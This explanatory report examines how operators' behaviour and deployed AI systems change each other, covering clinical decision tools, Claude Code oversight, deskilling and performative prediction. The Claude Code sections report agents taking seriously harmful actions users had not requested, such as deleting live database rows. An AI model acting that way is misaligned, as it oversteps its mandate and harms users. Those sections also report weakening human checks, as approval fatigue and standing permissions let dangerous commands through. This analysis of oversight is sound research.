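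In a typical novice session, Claude took about five actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command, and wrote about 600 words. In a typical expert session, it took about twelve actions per prompt and wrote about 3,200 words. By the strictest measure of success, which required evidence such as passing tests, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher.

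These figures do not show that a novice who keeps practising will go from five actions to twelve, because the ratings describe sessions, and the same person can be rated differently from one session to the next. In Anthropic's example, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. Experts may also bring different work. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% in the unadjusted figures.

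Even the 41% may not be due entirely to the user's knowledge. Claude rated expertise from the same transcript that contained the actions, so a session that went smoothly for other reasons could have made the user look more expert.

A better test would follow the same people over time, but the 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. People who do badly may also stop using the tool, which could raise the average number of actions per prompt even if nobody learned anything. For example, if half the users trigger 5 actions per prompt and half trigger 12, the average is 8.5. If half of the first group leaves, the average rises to 9.7.

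The report also shows that the share of sessions mainly spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Users may have learned to give instructions that lead to fewer bugs, but the mix of users was also changing. Among people outside software jobs, the fastest-growing groups were managers, salespeople and lawyers. A change in the mix of users could produce the same fall even if no one changed how they worked. For example, if the original users still spent 33% of their sessions fixing code, and newcomers who spent 5% accounted for half of all sessions by the end, the overall share would also be 19%.

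Anthropic also released more capable models in this period and changed Claude Code's settings in ways that affected its answers. A better model makes fewer mistakes that need fixing, so debugging could have declined even if users had typed the same requests as before. Users gained experience while the product was changing, and the trend alone can't separate the two effects.

One way around this is to compare people who use the same version on the same date but started at different times, although early adopters probably differ from latecomers. Another is to replay a person's early and late prompts on one fixed version, as Jahani and colleagues did with image generation. Replaying prompts is harder with an agent, because a user's second prompt responds to what the agent did after the first. How much operators let the agent do without asking is a separate habit that can change the number of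 actions it takes even if the prompts stay the same.

### Entries written for a particular output

An operator who knows how a model responds to an entry can choose what to enter to get that response. For example, if a hospital model orders an early scan for anyone with a pain score of 8 or more, a nurse worried about a patient with a score of 7 might enter 8.

Say 100 patients report a 7, of whom 10 are seriously ill, and another 100 report an 8, of whom 20 are. Nurses then enter half of the 7s as 8s. If they pick these patients at random, the model orders 150 scans and finds 25 seriously ill patients, so the share of useful scans drops from 20% to 17%. If the nurses can recognise serious illness and include all 10 sick patients, the scans find 30, and 20% are still useful. In that case the false entries help patients, because the nurses used information that wasn't in the model's inputs.

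In both cases the hospital's records become less accurate. A recorded 8 now sometimes stands for a true score of 7, so the relationship between the recorded score and the illness has changed, which is called concept drift. Any new model the hospital trains on these records will learn from the altered scores.

Operators can avoid an output by leaving out information, such as a symptom that would trigger a warning. They can also avoid one by adding information that is true and relevant. A doctor who explains why a patient needs an injection may do so only to prevent an alert, but the explanation still improves the record. An entry written to avoid an output can therefore be true, and it is hard to tell from the entry alone why someone wrote it.

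### AI Consult in Nairobi

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that depends heavily on what clinicians write. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built it into its patient records. When a clinician finishes an important field, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then leave the decision as it is or revise it, and the model checks any revision.

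From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The headline figure is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits for the AI group where the paper has 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.

Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. For visits in the main period, from March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

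The clinicians' entries also changed over time. In the AI group, the share of visits in which the model's first check of at least one field came back red fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. For the other clinicians, the software ran the same checks in the background without showing the results, and their figure stayed between 45% and 50%. Penda adjusted the tool's instructions and alert thresholds during the first month, but this would probably have lowered the figure in both groups, so the difference most likely came from the clinicians who saw the alerts. OpenAI, which funded the study, says these clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes.

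### Better care or better notes

The fall in red alerts could mean that clinicians gave better care, recorded more of what they already did, or entered whatever avoided alerts. The order of entries can also affect the number of alerts, because missing vital signs trigger a red alert. A clinician who enters them before moving on, instead of afterwards, avoids the alert without treating the patient differently.

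Some evidence points to better care. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Penda clinician describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. In the 2025 study, red alerts on the first check fell for treatment as well as for history. Physicians who rated the notes found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red and in 34% where it was green.

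But the physicians saw only the notes, so a clinician could improve their rating by writing more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other group. The largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in history-taking, where a rater can't easily tell whether the clinician didn't ask a question or didn't write down the answer.

Clinicians also had a reason to clear red alerts, because Penda tracked how many of their visits ended with an unresolved one, told them how they ranked among their colleagues, and coached them to improve. One clinician complained that the tool still gave a red alert for injections after they had documented that the patient was vomiting everything. This suggests clinicians sometimes expected an explanation to clear an alert, though nothing in the study shows that they made explanations up.

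Korom and colleagues found a 13% reduction in treatment errors when physicians rated the notes and a 22% reduction when GPT-4.1 did. One possible reason they mention is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Clinicians who had revised their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model may have produced notes that another rated favourably.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

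### The later trial

In summer 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a larger test of patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths.

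| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). NPR describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but before adjustment the share of patients whose treatment failed was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment could reverse the difference because the clinics contributed very unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group. The trial did not provide convincing evidence that patients did better with the tool.

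The trial did not rule out a benefit, either. The researchers had planned it to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Their results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool, which would have made the groups more alike.

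An expert panel reviewed the written records of 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. The trial added no incentives to follow the tool's advice, so a wish to rank well among colleagues is less likely to explain the improvement than in the earlier study. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the result as better decisions, but the panel judged those decisions from the written record.

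Results that depend less on how well a clinician writes mostly did not change. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure, although some of these groups were small. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient. This might reflect a real change in treatment, but the researchers added the analysis after the trial and treat it as exploratory.

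### A test with the patient in the room

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes mean better decisions. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Three academic physicians also rated some of the plans from the written notes alone.

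The health workers found the feedback helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The academic physicians preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

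The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Following the advice changed their entries without clearly making them more accurate.

This makes it more plausible that some of the improvement in Nairobi was in the notes alone. However, the Nigerian tool was a different prototype, and the health workers in the study did not treat the patients themselves. They also revised each plan right after getting feedback on it, whereas the fall in red alerts at Penda concerns what clinicians wrote before the tool responded. Abaluck and colleagues compared each patient's plan before and after feedback, but did not test whether the workers' first drafts improved over the four months.

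## How operators change their checking of outputs and actions

Operators also change how closely they check what a system produces. Suppose a model gets 5% of cases wrong, and the operator who reads its answers catches a share *d* of the errors. If the operator never spoils a correct answer, the organisation's final error rate is

*5% · (1 − d)*

If 5% of a model's outputs contain errors, an operator who catches 60% of the errors brings the rate down to 2%. If the operator later catches only 20%, the rate rises to 4%. The organisation now makes twice as many mistakes, but its log of the model's outputs looks the same as before.

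Overloaded reviewers check less because they run out of time. Operators with enough time can also start to check less, or differently, as they get used to a system.

### Why checking weakens

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when available information contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

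Alert fatigue means people respond to fewer alerts, including important ones, because they get too many unimportant ones. Habituation is the more general tendency to react less to a signal the more it repeats without consequences. Deskilling means people get worse at a task they have stopped practising.

| Process | What it predicts | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | People do worse with a wrong output than with none, possibly from the first day | Independent information and a reason to use it |
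| Alert fatigue | People respond to a smaller share of alerts as the number of alerts grows | Fewer and more relevant alerts |
| Habituation | People pay less attention to each repetition of the same prompt | A break, or a prompt that looks different |
| Loss of skill | People do worse when the system is off | Practice without the system |

When operators stop paying attention, the effect depends on which response takes the least effort. Doctors tired of drug warnings dismiss them, so the system has less influence on treatment, while programmers tired of permission requests approve them, so the system does more unsupervised.

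Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that people accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, and that doctors respond less to repeated AI prompts over a series of colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* illustrates automation bias with an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

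The review also covers an experiment on omission errors. Of the cancers that an AI system had missed, ten British screening readers found a median of 71% when working without the system, but only 39% when they could see its prompts. Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a working clinic would see. Neither followed the readers over time, so they show that a system can mislead people, but not whether this gets worse with months of use.

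Experience with a system can also make operators more sceptical, so that they check it more rather than less. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes start to ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are.

### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an organisational researcher and former US Army officer, used the term "practical drift" for a slower process in which whole groups move away from the written procedure through local shortcuts that work well from day to day. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he examined how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Helicopter crews were supposed to change radio frequency when they entered the no-fly zone, but they had got into the habit of staying on the old one. This caused no trouble until the fighter pilots, who were on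 the other frequency, mistook them for the enemy.

A shortcut like this can be reasonable on the evidence each person has. Take a programmer who reads every command before an AI agent runs it, and has seen *n* safe commands and no dangerous ones. A standard rule of thumb, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next command is dangerous at

*1 / (n + 2)*

Suppose reading a command takes 10 seconds and always reveals any danger, and the programmer expects the damage from a dangerous command to take an hour to repair. After n safe commands, reading the next one is worthwhile as long as the expected repair time it avoids, 3,600 / (n + 2) seconds, is more than 10 seconds. This stops being true after 358 safe commands.

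The programmer may misjudge the expected loss from unread commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the damage takes an eight-hour day to repair, the expected loss is about 29 seconds per command, so spending 10 seconds to read each one is still worthwhile. Yet 70% of programmers would see 358 safe commands in a row and have no reason to suspect the danger. Those who stop reading also stop collecting evidence, because they will notice a dangerous command only if its damage is obvious.

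An organisation whose safety procedure requires a person to review every command may keep relying on that review long after people have stopped doing it.

### Approvals as inputs to an agent

An operator's approvals and permission settings become part of an agent's input, so they affect what it does next as well as the final result. When the agent proposes an action, such as running a test or deleting a file, the software around it runs the action, blocks it or asks the operator, depending on the permission settings. The agent then chooses its next step based on the text it receives, which is the command's output if the action ran or a message that the operator refused if it did not.

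Operators' approval decisions also determine which actions the agent completes. If an operator approves each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that a task with *n* requests runs without a refusal is *pⁿ*. For a task with 20 requests, this is 54% when *p* is 97% and 82% when *p* is 99%. A slightly more permissive operator can therefore let an agent finish many more long tasks, and many more harmful ones, even though the underlying model has not changed.

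### Experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users' checking habits change with experience. When it was published, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. They could also interrupt Claude during a turn, which lasts from when it starts working until it stops.

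| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | about 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

One interpretation is that users check less as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, with experience, users let twice as many sessions run without approving anything, and that even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns.

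Anthropic favours a different interpretation, that users replace one kind of oversight with another. Users who approve each action have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Once they turn approval off, they have to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, so more interruptions would be a sign of active monitoring.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns doesn't show whether experienced users watch more closely, because the change of setting could account for all of it. For example, if all users, new or experienced, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic, then raising automatic approval from 20% to 40% of turns raises the average from 5% to 9%. In that case, interruptions partly replace approvals, but experienced users watch no more closely than beginners who use the same setting. Anthropic did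 not publish separate interruption rates for the two settings.

Users often interrupted for reasons other than stopping a mistake. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Other users had got enough help to continue alone, or wanted to do the next step themselves.

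An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act. That is enough if the agent is making an edit the user can undo, but not if it has already sent an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions developers' own agents took through the API were irreversible, but it has no such estimate for Claude Code. Even if irreversible actions are rare, one of them can do more damage than many reversible ones.

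The comparison may reflect differences between users as well as growing experience. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that some of the shift may come from people finding the setting they wanted, because manual approval was the default.

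Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The product and the models also improved, so staff may have needed to intervene less. An intervention count is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes there were to catch.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and early January. It rose steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that the increase came partly from users handing over longer tasks. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday, so the figure can also change with who uses the product.

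The study is good evidence that experienced users approve fewer actions in advance, but weak evidence that their monitoring makes up for this, because it did not measure how many harmful actions they stopped.

### Approving 97% of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex.

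A careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If two requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objects to nothing else approves 99.8%. People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. Still, the contrast shows that the same users often push back when they have a real choice to make.

The better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about.

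Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. From the published totals, the results break down as follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, having the testers check commands after the classifier would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943.

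Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Habituation would produce such a drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve them from the start.

Habituation during the session explains only a small part of the failure. Testers let through 83% of the dangerous commands early on and 95% later. Most were not reading closely enough even at the start, perhaps because they had already learned the habit on other projects. A break every 50 requests would at best bring them back to catching 17% of the dangerous commands.

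Anthropic reported these figures when it was announcing auto mode, and no independent group has yet repeated the experiment. The testers may have been less careful than developers whose own files are at risk, because they were not working on their own projects, or more careful, because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a classifier could score 100% by blocking everything.

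Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A language model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes sessions that the safety system did not flag.

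### Standing permissions and a new default

Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which let it run certain types of command without asking for permission each time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, which control the computer directly.

Some of these rules permit far more than they seem to. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets a Python program delete files, send data or start any other program. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command outright and another 43% have rules like the "python" one, which it considers practically equivalent. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The share is growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

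62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that users still see. If users have written rules for their safest and most frequent commands, the remaining requests should be riskier on average. An unchanged approval rate would then mean weaker checking.

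Standing permissions fit the pattern of practical drift. Claude Code was designed for a person to approve each action, and that procedure still existed in the settings, but many users had found ways around it that suited their daily work. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because fatigue from permission requests was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In auto mode, a classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that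 auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Administrators of enterprise accounts would get an email before the default changed for their organisations.

The new default changes an agent's behaviour even if its model and user stay the same. Users who used to approve each action by hand now get fewer requests, so more actions go ahead without a person seeing them. But users with a broad "python" rule get more checking than before, because auto mode ignores such rules so that commands cannot skip the classifier.

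The August change to the default also makes later data harder to compare with the February study. Before August, users who let Claude work without approvals had usually chosen to do so. A rise in such use after August may only mean that more users have kept the default.

### Colonoscopy without AI

Loss of skill is hard to observe while a system is in use, because the system may compensate for it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) were able to look for it at four Polish centres. In late 2021 these centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software was on for some days and off for others because of a trial, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

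The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate over about three months before the new system was introduced with the rate over three months afterwards. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The researchers excluded each centre's first 100 examinations with the system in place. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

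| | Without AI, before | Without AI, after | With AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the cause may be weaker attention rather than lost ability. The study cannot separate these explanations, and it lacks data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped.

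The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, who thinks the extra workload, rather than the AI, may have caused the decline. The centres that started with the highest rates had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

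The last column of the table is another reason for caution, because detection with AI was lower than detection without it had been a few months earlier. This difference could be due to chance. A loss of skill that showed only when the software was off would not explain it, but busier doctors or different patients could have lowered detection whether or not the software was on.

If the decline was real, it affects how researchers measure the benefit of AI. In the later period, detection was 2.9 points higher with the software than without it. Randomised trials treat such a gap as the benefit of AI, but Budzyń and colleagues point out that it may exist partly because doctors have become worse at working without the software.

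*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway that found no such decline. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

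| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after the software was removed differed clearly from its starting rate. The less experienced doctors' rate was higher than at the start, but most of that increase disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, because those with low detection rates did few of the examinations in the last phase. The increase is therefore not clear evidence that they learned from the software.

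The trials might have conflicting results because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline may occur during regular use and fade afterwards. That would fit a change in attention better than a lasting loss of skill.

The Norwegian result does not rule out harm, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors' odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, detection would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which inattentive doctors may be more likely to miss.

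### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, kept checking a risk-scoring system well enough to compensate for many of its errors. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the software labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

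The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared the workers' decisions with the original and corrected scores. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017.

The workers did use the tool. Before it arrived, they sent for investigation 58% of the cases that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they sent 71%. The share of all calls they sent for investigation stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for.

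But the workers partly corrected for errors in the scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low, and about 30% otherwise. Of the cases they visited, investigators opened more than half of those with underestimated scores and 15% of the rest, which suggests that the workers had recognised real risk. The workers corrected for overestimates less well, and overestimated cases were clearly less likely to be sent for investigation only at the highest scores. They sent 66% of all cases that the software labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

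The workers may have reacted to what the caller told them without noticing the fault. The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard, because some records had changed since the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the suspected abuser. If an investigation led to such a change, the recalculated score could match the worker's decision partly because of that decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

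It helped that the workers heard the call, which the model did not, and could look up the correct records themselves. The score was also one item in a decision they had to make anyway, so checking it was not a separate task. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, testers had to interrupt their own work to judge a command, and nearly every earlier request had probably been harmless.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) studied the same tool and found that its recommendations were more racially unequal than the decisions workers made with it. Workers' independent judgement therefore affected who was investigated as well as how many errors went uncorrected.

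Workers hired before August 2016 had learned to assess families without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later, who have always had one, would do as well. If not, checking could weaken as experienced staff leave, even if no individual worker becomes less careful.

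## How acting on predictions changes later data

Allegheny County's score estimates the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home. An investigation prompted by a high score may bring help that keeps the family together, or it may lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened. Either way, the prediction has changed the outcome that the county later uses to judge the prediction, an effect called performativity. This differs from the problem of selective labels, in which some outcomes are missing from the record.

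### A correct warning that looks wrong

Suppose a model flags 100 hospital patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff respond to the flags by treating all 100, which prevents half of those cases, so the records show only 20. The share of correct flags appears to have fallen from 40% to 20% because the 20 patients saved from deterioration by treatment look like false alarms.

If staff treat a share *a* of the flagged patients, chosen without regard to their risk, and treatment prevents a share *e* of the events, the share of flags that look correct is

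*40% · (1 − a · e)*

When patients are treated because a model flagged them, the model looks worse in later data the more effective the treatment is. If every flagged patient received a treatment that always worked, none would have the predicted outcome, and every flag would look like a false alarm.

Treatment also changes other measures of the model's performance. Suppose the hospital has another 900 patients whom the model does not flag, and 36 of them deteriorate. Without treatment, the model would have flagged 40 of the 76 patients who deteriorated, or 53%. In the records, it flagged 20 of 56, or 36%. The model also looks badly calibrated, because it predicted a 40% risk for the flagged patients and only 20% of them deteriorated.

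This problem mostly affects prognostic models. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) points out that treatment cannot change a diagnosis that was already true when the model made it. A patient with retinopathy still has it after a positive result from IDx-DR. But a diagnostic model can alter the data for later prognostic models, because the patients it finds get earlier care.

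Performativity may have contributed to the decline of Kopanitsa's intensive-care system. The system's high predictions became too high, which would happen if clinicians successfully treated the patients it flagged. That would not explain why its low predictions became too low, so there was probably another cause as well.

### What happens after retraining

The 100 patients still get their alerts as long as the hospital leaves the model unchanged. They could lose those alerts if someone sees the apparent decline and retrains the model on the new records.

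Suppose the hospital sends an alert when the predicted risk is above 30%. In the new records, patients like these have a risk of 20%, so the retrained model no longer flags them. If staff had treated them because of the alerts, the treatment stops and 40 out of 100 such patients deteriorate, as they did before the alerts. The next model is trained on these records, so it predicts a risk of 40% and the alerts resume. The hospital alternates between a model that flags these patients and one that doesn't, and each model's predictions differ from the outcomes recorded while it was in use.

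Davis and colleagues warn that updating a model on data affected by its own predictions may mean "updating away useful signals". Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) show in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibration. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) describe the same feedback loop for sepsis in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, where a later model could learn from patients who were treated early that high-risk patients are safe.

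A frozen model avoids this loop, but its predictions can still change its later inputs. Many hospital models score the same patient every few hours. If an alert leads a doctor to give fluids and the patient's heart rate falls, the next score will be lower because of the previous one.

### When errors enter the record

In the opposite loop, acting on a wrong prediction makes it look right. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. The doctors believe the prediction and switch from treatment to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure. The patient dies, and the record supports the prediction.

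A prediction can introduce errors into later data even when it has no effect on the patient. If a model suggests a diagnosis and the doctor accepts it without checking, the suggestion becomes the outcome label. For example, if a model suggests diagnoses for 100 patients and gets 70 right, but doctors correct only 10 of the 30 mistakes, 90 suggestions will appear correct in the records. A model trained on those records will learn from 20 wrong labels.

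| | Treatment prevents the outcome | Operators copy or fulfil an error |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction was | right | wrong |
| The records make it look | wrong | right |
| After retraining, the model | flags too few such patients | flags too many |

The loop with copied errors is harder to notice, because measured accuracy stays the same or improves. Both loops can also run at once in the same hospital and partly cancel out in the averages, while different patients are harmed by each. <!-- -->

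Similar loops exist outside medicine. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, cite an analysis of Zillow, an American property website whose overestimates of property prices pushed actual prices up. They also cite a mathematical result showing that if a city sends officers to each area in proportion to the crimes officers discover there, it eventually sends all of them to the area that began with slightly more crime.

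### Data that depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the problem in a general form. Machine learning usually assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with *D(θ)*, the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when an organisation uses a model with parameters *θ*. Let *ℓ(Z; θ)* be the loss, or penalty, for the model's prediction on a case *Z*. The model's average loss on the data it helps to create is its performative risk:

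*PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)*

The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the cases. Ordinary retraining ignores the second role. It takes the data that arose under the current model, *θₜ*, and finds the parameters that fit them best:

*θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)*

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

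*ε < γ / β*

Here *ε* limits how strongly the data react when the parameters change, *γ* describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Retraining settles if the data react weakly enough to the model and the loss has a sharp enough minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ/γ*. If that ratio is 0.5, at most about 3% of the original distance is left after five rounds.

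The hospital example shows why the reaction has to be weak. Suppose doctors treat patients more intensively the higher the predicted risk *p*, so that the recorded risk is

*r(p) = 0.4 − ε · p*

With *ε* = 0.5, a prediction of 40% leads to a recorded risk of 20%, as before. The model first predicts 40%, then 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5% after successive retrainings, and its predictions settle at 26.7%. If the loss is the squared error, *γ* equals *β*, so the condition for convergence is *ε* < 1. With *ε* = 1, the predictions alternate between 40% and 0% forever.

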